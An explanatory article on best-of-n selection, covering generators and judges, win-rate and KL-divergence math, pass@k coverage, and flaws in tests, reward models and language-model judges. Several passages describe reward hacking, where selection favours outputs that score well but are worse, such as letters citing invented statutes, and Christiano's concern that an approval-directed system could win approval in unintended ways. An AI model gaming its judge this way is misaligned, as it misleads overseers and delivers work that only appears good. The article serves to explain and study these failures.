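# Best-of-n selection: generating many outputs and letting a human or automated judge choose

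## What best-of-n selection is and where it comes from

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better output from a generative model by running it n times on the same request, comparing the results and keeping one. It works for text, images, computer programs and proposed actions, and its simplest form doesn't change the model.

Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back and asks a language model for a letter to her landlord. She submits the same request four times, reads the drafts and sends the third. The language model is the generator, which produces the outputs to choose from. Each draft is a candidate, and the tenant is the judge. A test, a proof checker or another model could also be the judge.

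The drafts differ because a language model writes partly by chance. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A draft that happens to open with "I was surprised" goes on differently from one that opens with "Under the terms of our lease". Taken together, the probabilities give every possible letter some chance of appearing, and this spread of chances is the base distribution: the generator's distribution of outputs before anyone selects. The four draws are independent, which means that the generator does not have the first draft in view when it writes the second. (Asking for "four different versions" in a single message is another procedure, since the model then writes the later versions with the earlier ones in front of it.)

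The tenant wants a letter that gets the deposit back. A draft's true quality is how good it is by the standard that matters, which here is whether it would achieve that. She cannot observe true quality while she is choosing, so she ranks the four drafts by her impression of their tone, clarity and accuracy. Her ranking supplies the proxy score, the score the judge gives, which stands in for true quality. The two usually agree, but one draft may cite a housing statute that does not exist and look the most persuasive because of that citation.

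### The procedure

The whole algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the generator, all for the same request.
2. Have the judge score each one.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe best-of-n selection formally. For a request $x$, the generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The judge assigns each a score $\hat r(x, y_i)$, and the procedure returns the candidate with the highest score. True quality is a separate function, $r^*(x, y)$, which might measure agreement with human preferences, whether a proof passes a checker, or whether a program passes its tests. None of the three steps uses $r^*$, so whatever the procedure achieves for true quality comes from the agreement between $\hat r$ and $r^*$.

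*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that because the candidates are independent, a computer with enough spare capacity can generate all n at once. A larger n therefore takes more computation but not necessarily a proportionally longer wait. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n, although statisticians use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, in which draws continue until one passes an acceptance test.

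A person can't read thousands of candidate letters, so the judge is often a reward model, a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. People look at pairs of outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the preferred output the higher score. Because people only compare outputs for the same request, scores for different requests can't be meaningfully compared, as Jacobson and colleagues note. If a poem scores 3 and a letter scores 2, that doesn't mean the poem is better. Best-of-n only needs to rank the candidates for one request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as using the reward model to rerank finished outputs, not as an objective for training the generator.

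The method helps only if two conditions hold. First, the generator must have enough coverage, meaning that it puts enough probability on good outputs for a reasonable number of samples to include one. If only one letter in a hundred would get the deposit back, four drafts will usually contain no such letter, however carefully the judge reads them. Second, the judge must recognise a good letter when there is one. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a larger n widens the range of candidates but improves the final answer only if the candidates differ enough and the selector is reliable.

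Selection can do harm when the judge makes systematic errors. Reward hacking is selection or training that raises the proxy score while true quality falls. If the tenant asked for four hundred drafts instead of four, the generator would have a hundred times as many chances to produce an impressive invented statute, and she would choose that draft because her rule is to send the most persuasive one. This can happen without any intention to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the effect as an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim, originally from economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

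Researchers quantify how strongly a judge selects using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the base distribution. Its unit here is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. With no selection, the divergence is zero. If the tenant kept requesting drafts until one fell in what she considers the best quarter of all the letters the generator might write, the divergence would be $-\ln(1/4)$, about 1.39 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, as OpenAI explains, so once n is large, each doubling of n adds roughly the same small amount.

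### What happens to a choice

The tenant may simply send the letter. In that case, the generator's base distribution stays the same, and the next tenant who wants a letter of the same standard needs another n drafts and another round of reading.

The company that runs the generator may instead record which drafts win and train the generator on them, so that it becomes more likely to write such a letter on the first attempt. This is called distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop. For each request, the generator writes typically 4 to 64 responses, a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, further training teaches the generator to imitate the winners, and the cycle repeats. Each round therefore starts from a base distribution that earlier choices have shifted. If a judge that favors invented statutes is used only once, it spoils one letter, but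 in this loop it trains the generator to keep inventing them.

Choices among candidates can be used to train judges as well as generators. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines what a reward model learns from comparisons drawn from pools of candidates for the same request. A human annotator, an existing reward model or a language model marks the preferred and dispreferred candidates.

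The tenant can also get help before choosing. She can ask the model to check whether the statute exists, list what each draft leaves out, or argue against her favourite. She still makes the choice, but she can consider things she would have missed alone. This is a small example of amplification, which means making a judge or agent more capable by giving it more time, copies or assistance. Amplification combines well with retraining, because a generator trained on these better-informed choices can give better help in the next round. However, the model may have the same blind spots when it assesses the drafts as when it wrote them.

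Selection can arguably make a system more deliberative, in the sense that its output results from considering and comparing alternatives rather than giving the first response. A generator that writes a single letter produces a likely continuation of the request and stops. If it writes four drafts and a judge picks one, the output depends on a comparison, and a different set of drafts might have led to a different letter. The deliberation belongs to the system as a whole, because the generator still only produces likely continuations, one at a time, without access to the other drafts.

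Some psychologists describe human choice in a similar way. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, propose that habit brings to mind a few actions that have generally worked well, and that deliberate planning then weighs them against the present situation. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* supports the habitual first step with nine experiments on 3,972 US residents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, mention this two-step process as a possibility. In their theory, people decide by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They think that most everyday behaviour involves no slow second step. Their later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*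 (2026), treats listing options and picking the best as one learned habit of thought among others, and deliberation as a long chain of thought. On this account, if two candidate answers are in mind at once, the network that produced them also chooses between them, whereas in best-of-n the judge scores the outputs in a separate step.

### Origins

Early artificial intelligence researchers called the basic pattern generate-and-test. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, made it central to their 1975 Turing Award lecture, where they said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford group began in 1965, used this approach in chemistry. It listed molecular structures compatible with a chemical formula, predicted the mass spectrum of each, and compared the predictions with the measured spectrum.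 Generators of that kind enumerated candidates by rule and, given enough time, would reach every structure the rules allowed. A language model samples from a learned distribution, so whether it produces a particular candidate is a matter of probability. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a program-writing system from 2022, follows the same generate-and-test pattern. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes it as sampling programs on a large scale, then filtering and clustering them by how they behave when run, until only a small set remains to submit.

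Generate-and-test needs an explicit test, but for some purposes nobody can write one. Interactive evolution has a person choose instead. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that filled the screen with branching figures he called biomorphs. The user picked one, and the program displayed a new set of slightly mutated copies of it. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims applied the same scheme to images. His program mutated the mathematical expressions that produced the images, and viewers kept the pictures they found interesting, so nobody had to define "interesting". Much of the result came from repeating the selection, because each choice determined what the next screen would offer. In this respect the technique resembles retraining on chosen outputs, although the mutation rules stayed fixed and only the starting point changed.

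The word "reranking" comes from language technology. Machine translation systems of the early 2000s often produced an n-best list, the n translations that the system's own model ranked most probable, and passed it to a second model that could examine whole sentences and reorder the list. The entries came from the top of the first model's distribution rather than from random sampling, and many differed by only a word or two, which left the second model little to choose from.

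Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came to selection in the mid-2010s through a different problem, that of how a machine should decide what to do. He proposed an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He called such agents approval-directed, in contrast to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their likely outcomes. A goal-directed chess program should play the move that wins even if no human can see why it wins, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would rate highest, so its play can be no better than the overseer can appreciate.

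Christiano accepted that ceiling because he hoped the approach would make mistakes easier to correct. A capable agent given a slightly wrong goal may resist every attempt to correct it. He argued that an overseer who rated actions lazily would more likely end up with a lackadaisical agent, and would notice the problem. The overseer could also approve changes to the agent's design, including better ways of overseeing it, so nobody would have to get everything right at the start.

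Like best-of-n, an approval-directed agent picks the highest-rated option, but it ranks actions by predicted ratings rather than a judge's actual scores, and it considers every available action rather than a sample. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a training procedure. The system carries out most of the actions that a learning algorithm proposes, but sends a small random share to a human operator, who scores them with the help of assistants built on the same principle. Training then favours actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. The main danger Christiano listed is that a sufficiently capable system might find ways to obtain approval that its users never intended, which is reward hacking with a person as the judge.

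The present form of best-of-n took shape in 2020 and 2021, when researchers at OpenAI combined large language models with judges trained on examples. They applied it to summaries, school mathematics problems, and WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. By then, language models could write fluent candidates for almost any request, and a trained judge could score any number of them.

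## How much n samples can gain with an accurate judge

If the judge never errs, the candidate with the highest proxy score is always the one with the highest true quality. Real judges do err, but assuming a perfect one makes the gain easy to calculate and gives an upper limit, because no selection method can do better than always picking the best of the same n candidates.

### Success rates and win rates

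Some tasks have a pass mark. The tenant's letter either gets the deposit back or doesn't. If each draft would succeed with probability $p$, and the generator writes the drafts independently, then all n fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and an accurate judge will pick it out. If one letter in a hundred would work, four drafts include a working letter about 4% of the time, and a hundred drafts do so 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 300 drafts, or more generally about $3/p$ of them when $p$ is small.

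Other tasks have no pass mark, only better and worse outputs. For these, researchers use the win rate, which is how often the best of n beats a single fresh output from the same generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a short argument for its value. Draw n + 1 outputs, hand n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the opponent. If no two are equally good, each of the n + 1 has the same chance of being the best of all. The opponent is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability

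$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If an accurate judge picks the best of n outputs, the chance that it is better than one more output from the same generator is n/(n+1), assuming no ties. For n = 4 that is 80%. The chance doesn't depend on how quality is distributed, so it is the same for letters, pictures and programs.

In a post for the research lab Answer.AI, Whitaker (2024) applies this to images. Two systems use the same image generator, but system A makes one picture and shows it, while system B makes four and shows the best. You would prefer B's picture 80% of the time, which Whitaker contrasts with the improvements of a few percent that developers of image models advertise. The 80% comes from a thought experiment, not measured preferences, and it assumes that B always shows the picture you would like best of its four. If B chose at random, its win rate would be 50%.

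A win rate also depends on the opponent. Whitaker had Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, write ten answers to each request and used a reward model to choose among them. This raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard from 20.5% to 29.0%. The formula gives 91% for n = 10, but that is the win rate against Llama's own single answers. The leaderboard's opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, and neither the reward model nor the language model that scored the comparisons was an accurate judge.

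### Why the returns diminish

The win rate reaches 91% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100, after which it can barely rise further. It measures how often the chosen output is better but not by how much, so a slight improvement counts the same as a large one.

The size of the gain depends on how quality varies, which is usually assumed to follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. The best of 10 is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Suppose the tenant's drafts average 60 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10 would average 67.7 points, the best of 100 72.5, and the best of 1,000 76.2. The first nine extra drafts add 7.7 points, the next ninety add 4.8, and the next nine hundred add 3.7.

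This happens because the best of n is an output that turns up about once in n draws. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 yields an output that is ten times rarer. But outputs thin out so fast in the upper tail of a bell curve that one ten times rarer is only slightly better, and each further tenfold increase adds less than the last. For very large n, the expected best grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations.

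The gain from a larger n depends on how quality is distributed. If quality were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 10 drafts would already average 91, so another 990 drafts could add little. If a few rare outputs were far better than the rest, as may be true of research ideas, increasing n would keep helping even when n was already large. For any distribution, the gain scales with the spread. When the standard deviation is half a point instead of 5, the best of 1,000 is only 1.6 points above the average.

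### How far selection moves the outputs

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the same kind of reasoning. Give every possible output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the generator's outputs that it beats. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. The best of n has a rank below $t$ only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability $t^n$, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the outputs that win:

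$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | Win rate against one fresh sample | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean (normal quality) | KL divergence by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that the generator never produces the same output twice. Their simplest counterexample is a generator that flips a fair coin, with a judge that prefers heads. Best-of-n returns heads with probability $1-2^{-n}$. Even when heads is nearly certain, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The win rate against a single flip levels off at 75%, because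 that flip is also heads half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

The size of the error depends on the request. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. A model almost never writes the same page-long letter word for word twice, so the formula is nearly exact for the tenant's letter. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n of about 20 with Gemma 9B, a Google model. Papers that relied on the formula erred in a harmless direction, by overstating how far best-of-n had moved the outputs.

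Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence from the base distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the optimum, which multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the output's rank, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the constant $c$ sets how strongly high ranks are favoured. Best-of-n uses the factor $nu^{n-1}$ instead. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum, by the paper's formulas, wins 67.6%. So no training method can produce a generator that stays as close to the base distribution and wins noticeably more often.

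That result assumes no ties and concerns only the win rate. It also uses KL divergence as the measure of unwanted change, and Gui and colleagues themselves have doubts about that measure. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

Two methods with similar divergence can also need very different numbers of samples. The tenant who keeps requesting drafts until one falls in the best quarter moves the outputs by 1.39 nats, almost as far as best-of-10 does. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, she wins 87.5% of the time, against 90.9% for best-of-10. But she needs only four drafts on average, and with a fixed four drafts she would win 80% of the time. If she needs to limit the number of drafts and can tolerate the drift, stopping at a threshold is better, provided she knows beforehand what a best-quarter letter looks like.

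### Coverage and repeated sampling

The success formula needs a value for $p$, which depends on the generator. To measure a generator, researchers take a set of problems with reliable checks, draw many candidates for each, and find the fraction of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call this fraction coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*. Programmers call it pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single try. With an accurate judge, coverage is exactly the share of problems that best-of-n solves.

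Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests to check the repairs, they made 250 attempts at each fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model. Coverage rose from 15.9% to 56%, when the best single-attempt score by any system was 43%. Over 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems, and from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The MATH figure may include many lucky guesses, since only the final answer is checked and each problem gets 10,000 tries. Programs and repairs are much less likely to pass their tests by luck.

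Repeated sampling could also cost less than using a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are 2024 models and prices, and a fault counted as solved for DeepSeek if any of the five repairs passed the tests.

These gains are large, but far smaller than the success formula predicts if every fault is equally likely to be repaired. With a 15.9% chance per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of the faults, but 250 attempts solved only 56%. The 15.9% is an average over faults that the model nearly always repairs and faults that it almost never does. Extra attempts are unnecessary for the first group and seldom enough for the second. For example, a model that always solves a sixth of the problems and never solves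 the rest has an average success rate of 17%, and its coverage is still 17% after a million attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that whenever difficulty varies, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates coverage. As attempts increase, coverage approaches the share of problems that the model has some chance of solving.

### Why the curves follow power laws

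Brown and colleagues found that they could often fit the logarithm of coverage with a power law in the number of attempts, although a few coverage curves strayed from it, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. Under this power law, when coverage is high, the failure rate falls by about the same factor every time the number of attempts doubles.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because the failure rate on any single problem is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked this with Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and only the average over problems followed a power law.

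The explanation lies in the hardest problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved every problem whose $p$ is well above $1/k$, so the remaining failures come mostly from problems whose $p$ is around $1/k$ or lower. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

so doubling the attempts roughly halves the failures. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the density of problems near $p=0$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, with $C$ and $b$ positive constants, the failure rate for large k is about $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here only supplies a constant. A small $b$ means many nearly hopeless problems and a slow curve. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE*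 works through the opposite case: *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that when very hard problems become rare fast enough towards $p=0$, failure falls faster than any power law.

Training changes the exponent because it changes which problems are hard. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports approximate power laws on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with steeper slopes for models that had more training compute. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the effect in a linear model that can be solved mathematically, in which training makes hard cases rarer. This evidence suggests that a better-trained generator succeeds more often on the first attempt and that its failure rate falls faster with each further attempt.

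Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the common method for predicting the results of many samples from only a few per problem is inaccurate. That method fits a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are linked, and the true power law may only emerge at larger numbers of samples than were measured. The researchers instead estimate how success rates vary across problems, using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, and spend more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems. Their predictions were much closer to the actual results from 10,000 samples per problem.

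Still, any such forecast depends on the assumed family. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n samples per problem do not in general determine coverage beyond n attempts, no matter how many problems one tests. They construct two populations of problems that give identical results at 64 samples per problem, but with further samples the failure rate falls as a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other. Using 16 samples per problem from Brown and colleagues' data, they also calculated the range of possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts. The highest rate consistent with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the problem set. Measuring performance at 1,000 attempts therefore supports a much stronger claim than extrapolating from fewer.

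### Near-duplicates and searching over plans

A low $p$ often comes from a generator that keeps having the same wrong idea. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, found that repeated requests for a program often produced small variations on one approach, even with the sampling set to be quite random. The draws are still independent in the statistical sense. The base distribution is just narrow, so two hundred programs may amount to a handful of attempts. (Training can make it narrower: in some of their comparisons, a model with further training on instructions beat its untrained counterpart at one attempt and lost at many.)

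Wang and colleagues tested whether the idea behind a program determines if it works. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write five solution sketches in plain English for each of 75 programming problems, then write 25 programs from each sketch. The programs from a given sketch tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail. If a sketch is wrong, another program from it is very unlikely to pass, so it would be better to sample from a different sketch.

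Their method, PlanSearch, does this systematically. The model first lists a few observations about the problem, usually three to six, such as "use binary search". It then derives further observations from each single observation and each pair. The model writes a strategy in words from each resulting set, is told that the strategy is wrong, and writes a second one. Finally, it turns each strategy into pseudocode and then into a program. Many of the observations are false, which is acceptable because the tests at the end reject programs that don't work.

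The table below shows results on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems. The middle column is plain best-of-n with the benchmark's own tests as the judge.

| Model | 1 program | 200 programs, plain sampling | 200 programs, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
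| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 15 points from 200 plain samples and another 21 from varying the plans. The paper's abstract compares the 77.0% with scores from other models, 41.4% from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 60.6% from GPT-4o. PlanSearch added almost nothing for o1-mini, an early model that reasons at length before answering, perhaps because it already explores alternatives within a single attempt. The other four models in the table answer without such reasoning, so their gains may not carry over to the reasoning models in use now.

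PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, including for Claude, because spreading attempts over many ideas means fewer of them follow the most likely one. It also used about 1,428 tokens (words or word fragments) per program, against 244 for plain sampling. When both methods used the same number of tokens, PlanSearch did better only from about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for roughly 7 programs with PlanSearch or 41 with plain sampling. Plain sampling is therefore the better choice when only a few thousand tokens are available per problem.

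### What the generator never produces

PlanSearch helps because it changes what the generator is likely to write, which selection alone cannot do. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried, which had up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better, but in the same data Singh and Singh count 87 of the 140 problems for which none of its 10,000 programs was correct, so even a perfect judge would have had no correct program to choose.

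Zero successes in 10,000 samples are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. A language model typically gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write a correct program for every problem. With n samples, the judge can choose an output only if it is among them, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's chance of appearing in a single sample. Suppose only one letter would persuade this landlord, and each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of being that letter. A tenant who judges a thousand drafts without error will send it at most one time in a thousand.

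## Automated judges: tests, proof checkers, reward models and language models

The gains calculated so far are upper limits, because they assume a judge that never errs. Automated judges are nearly that reliable in formal mathematics but much less so in most other work. They can accept a wrong candidate (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). False positives are usually harder to repair, because a later sample may replace a good candidate that was rejected, while a bad one that was accepted may become the final output. A larger n also adds more bad candidates that the judge could accept.

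### Proof checkers and unit tests

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class it as an oracle, a judge with no false positives. It can still run out of time on a valid proof, in which case more candidates can be generated until one passes.

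A proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the original question. A person or a model has to translate the question first, and the checker will accept a valid proof even if the question was translated badly. Choosing the right translation requires a different, weaker judge. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a trained model that chose among eight candidate encodings scored 0.64, compared with 0.58 for random choice.

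A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of such tests returns pass or fail, or the share of tests passed. A suite gives false positives when it omits inputs on which a wrong program would fail. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

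Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that people had already screened for quality. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 could be much lower, since the auditors picked the problems most likely to have flawed tests.

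False negatives matter most when there are few candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model judged an agent's bug fixes. A single fix was right 32.5% of the time. Submitting it only if the judge rated it above 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no other candidate to submit.

### The ceiling set by false positives

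Suppose that each candidate is right with probability $p$, and that the judge accepts a right candidate with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A candidate is then both right and accepted with probability $pt$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

This expression does not contain n, so drawing more samples yields more accepted candidates without changing the proportion that are correct.

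If $p=1\%$, $t=1$ and $f=1\%$, then about 100 of 10,000 candidates are right, and all of them pass. About 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass, so about half of what the judge accepts is wrong, even though it lets through only one wrong candidate in a hundred.

With small n, the chance that nothing passes at all also matters. If the system picks at random from the accepted candidates, and their errors are independent, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

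$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f.$$

| n | Success with a perfect judge | Success with f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.3% |

At n = 10 the flawed judge is nearly as good as the perfect one, so a trial with a few samples would not reveal the flaw. Cutting $f$ to 0.1% raises the ceiling to 91%. If $f$ stays at 1% but the problem is harder, with $p=0.1\%$, the ceiling falls to 9%. The ceiling is lowest on hard problems, where large n would otherwise help most.

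Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and a similar set of programming tasks, MBPP. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, used the original tests as the judge, and measured true quality with much larger test suites. Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so generating more samples could not close the gap.

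The study also scored the models with a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even though computation did not count against the score. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later acceptances came increasingly from hard tasks, where a program that passes is less likely to be correct. Much of this problem came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would allow more attempts.

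Those were models from 2024 and earlier. Iyengar reanalysed 17 of them and found what looks like the opposite pattern on HumanEval: the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o. Both results can hold, because the earlier one is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar's is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. A strong model's mistakes are subtle, so the tests miss a larger share of them, but it makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then with those values of $f$ and $t=1$, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 95% of the strong model's. Because $f$ depends on the generator, it has to be measured again when the generator changes.

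When a judge gives scores, best-of-n returns the top-scoring candidate rather than a random one above a threshold. As n grows, the chance that it is right approaches the share of right answers among candidates with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates above the threshold. If the highest scores go mostly to wrong answers that look good, a larger n makes the chosen output worse.

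### Trained verifiers and reward models

For most questions nobody can write a test, so researchers train a model to judge the answers instead. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, they sampled 100 solutions and chose the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once.

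Labels of that kind reward a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, instead had people label about 800,000 individual steps and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Choosing by this score solved 78% of a sample of problems from the MATH set, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on final answers and 70% for majority voting.

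The step scores still have to be combined into one number, and the choice of method matters. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* tried five methods for judging formal encodings and measured how reliably a right encoding outscored a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The step verifier reached between 0.76 and 0.80, depending on the method, while a model that gave its judgement in words reached 0.96. *HSRM* (2026) instead trains a verifier on the generator's internal activations. This verifier beat the best of several rules that need little compute, such as preferring the answer to which the generator assigned the highest probability, in 12 of 16 settings. It gained little from more than 16 candidates, partly because many of the pools contained almost no further right answers.

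A reward model also scores each candidate, but it is trained on people's preferences rather than correct answers, so anything that tends to accompany preferred outputs can raise the score. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) give length as an example in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. A reward model scoring the tenant's letters might therefore favour a longer one that is no more likely to get the deposit back.

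RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) tests reward models under conditions close to those of best-of-n. For most requests, it presents one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the good one the highest score. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the change in format, since random guessing scores 25% with four answers, compared with 50% on the pairs used in the first version.

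A judge can also look better than it is if the test pools scores across requests. Iyengar found that a judge of software repairs separated good repairs from bad with a reliability of 0.79 when all faults were pooled, but 0.75 when the repairs were for the same fault. Some of the pooled figure came from recognising which faults were easy, which doesn't help the judge choose among repairs for a single fault.

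### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge without special training. It takes the request, one or more candidates and an instruction, and returns a verdict, a score or a preference between two candidates. It can also write criticisms for a person to read, but here its own judgment determines which candidate is chosen. This makes it the most widely usable automated judge, but also one of the harder ones to trust.

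The order in which candidates appear can sway a language model judge. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which had models answer questions about videos, found that weak judges relied on an answer's position in the list instead of the video. A common precaution, used in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Language models also often overlook errors in a text unless they are told where to look.

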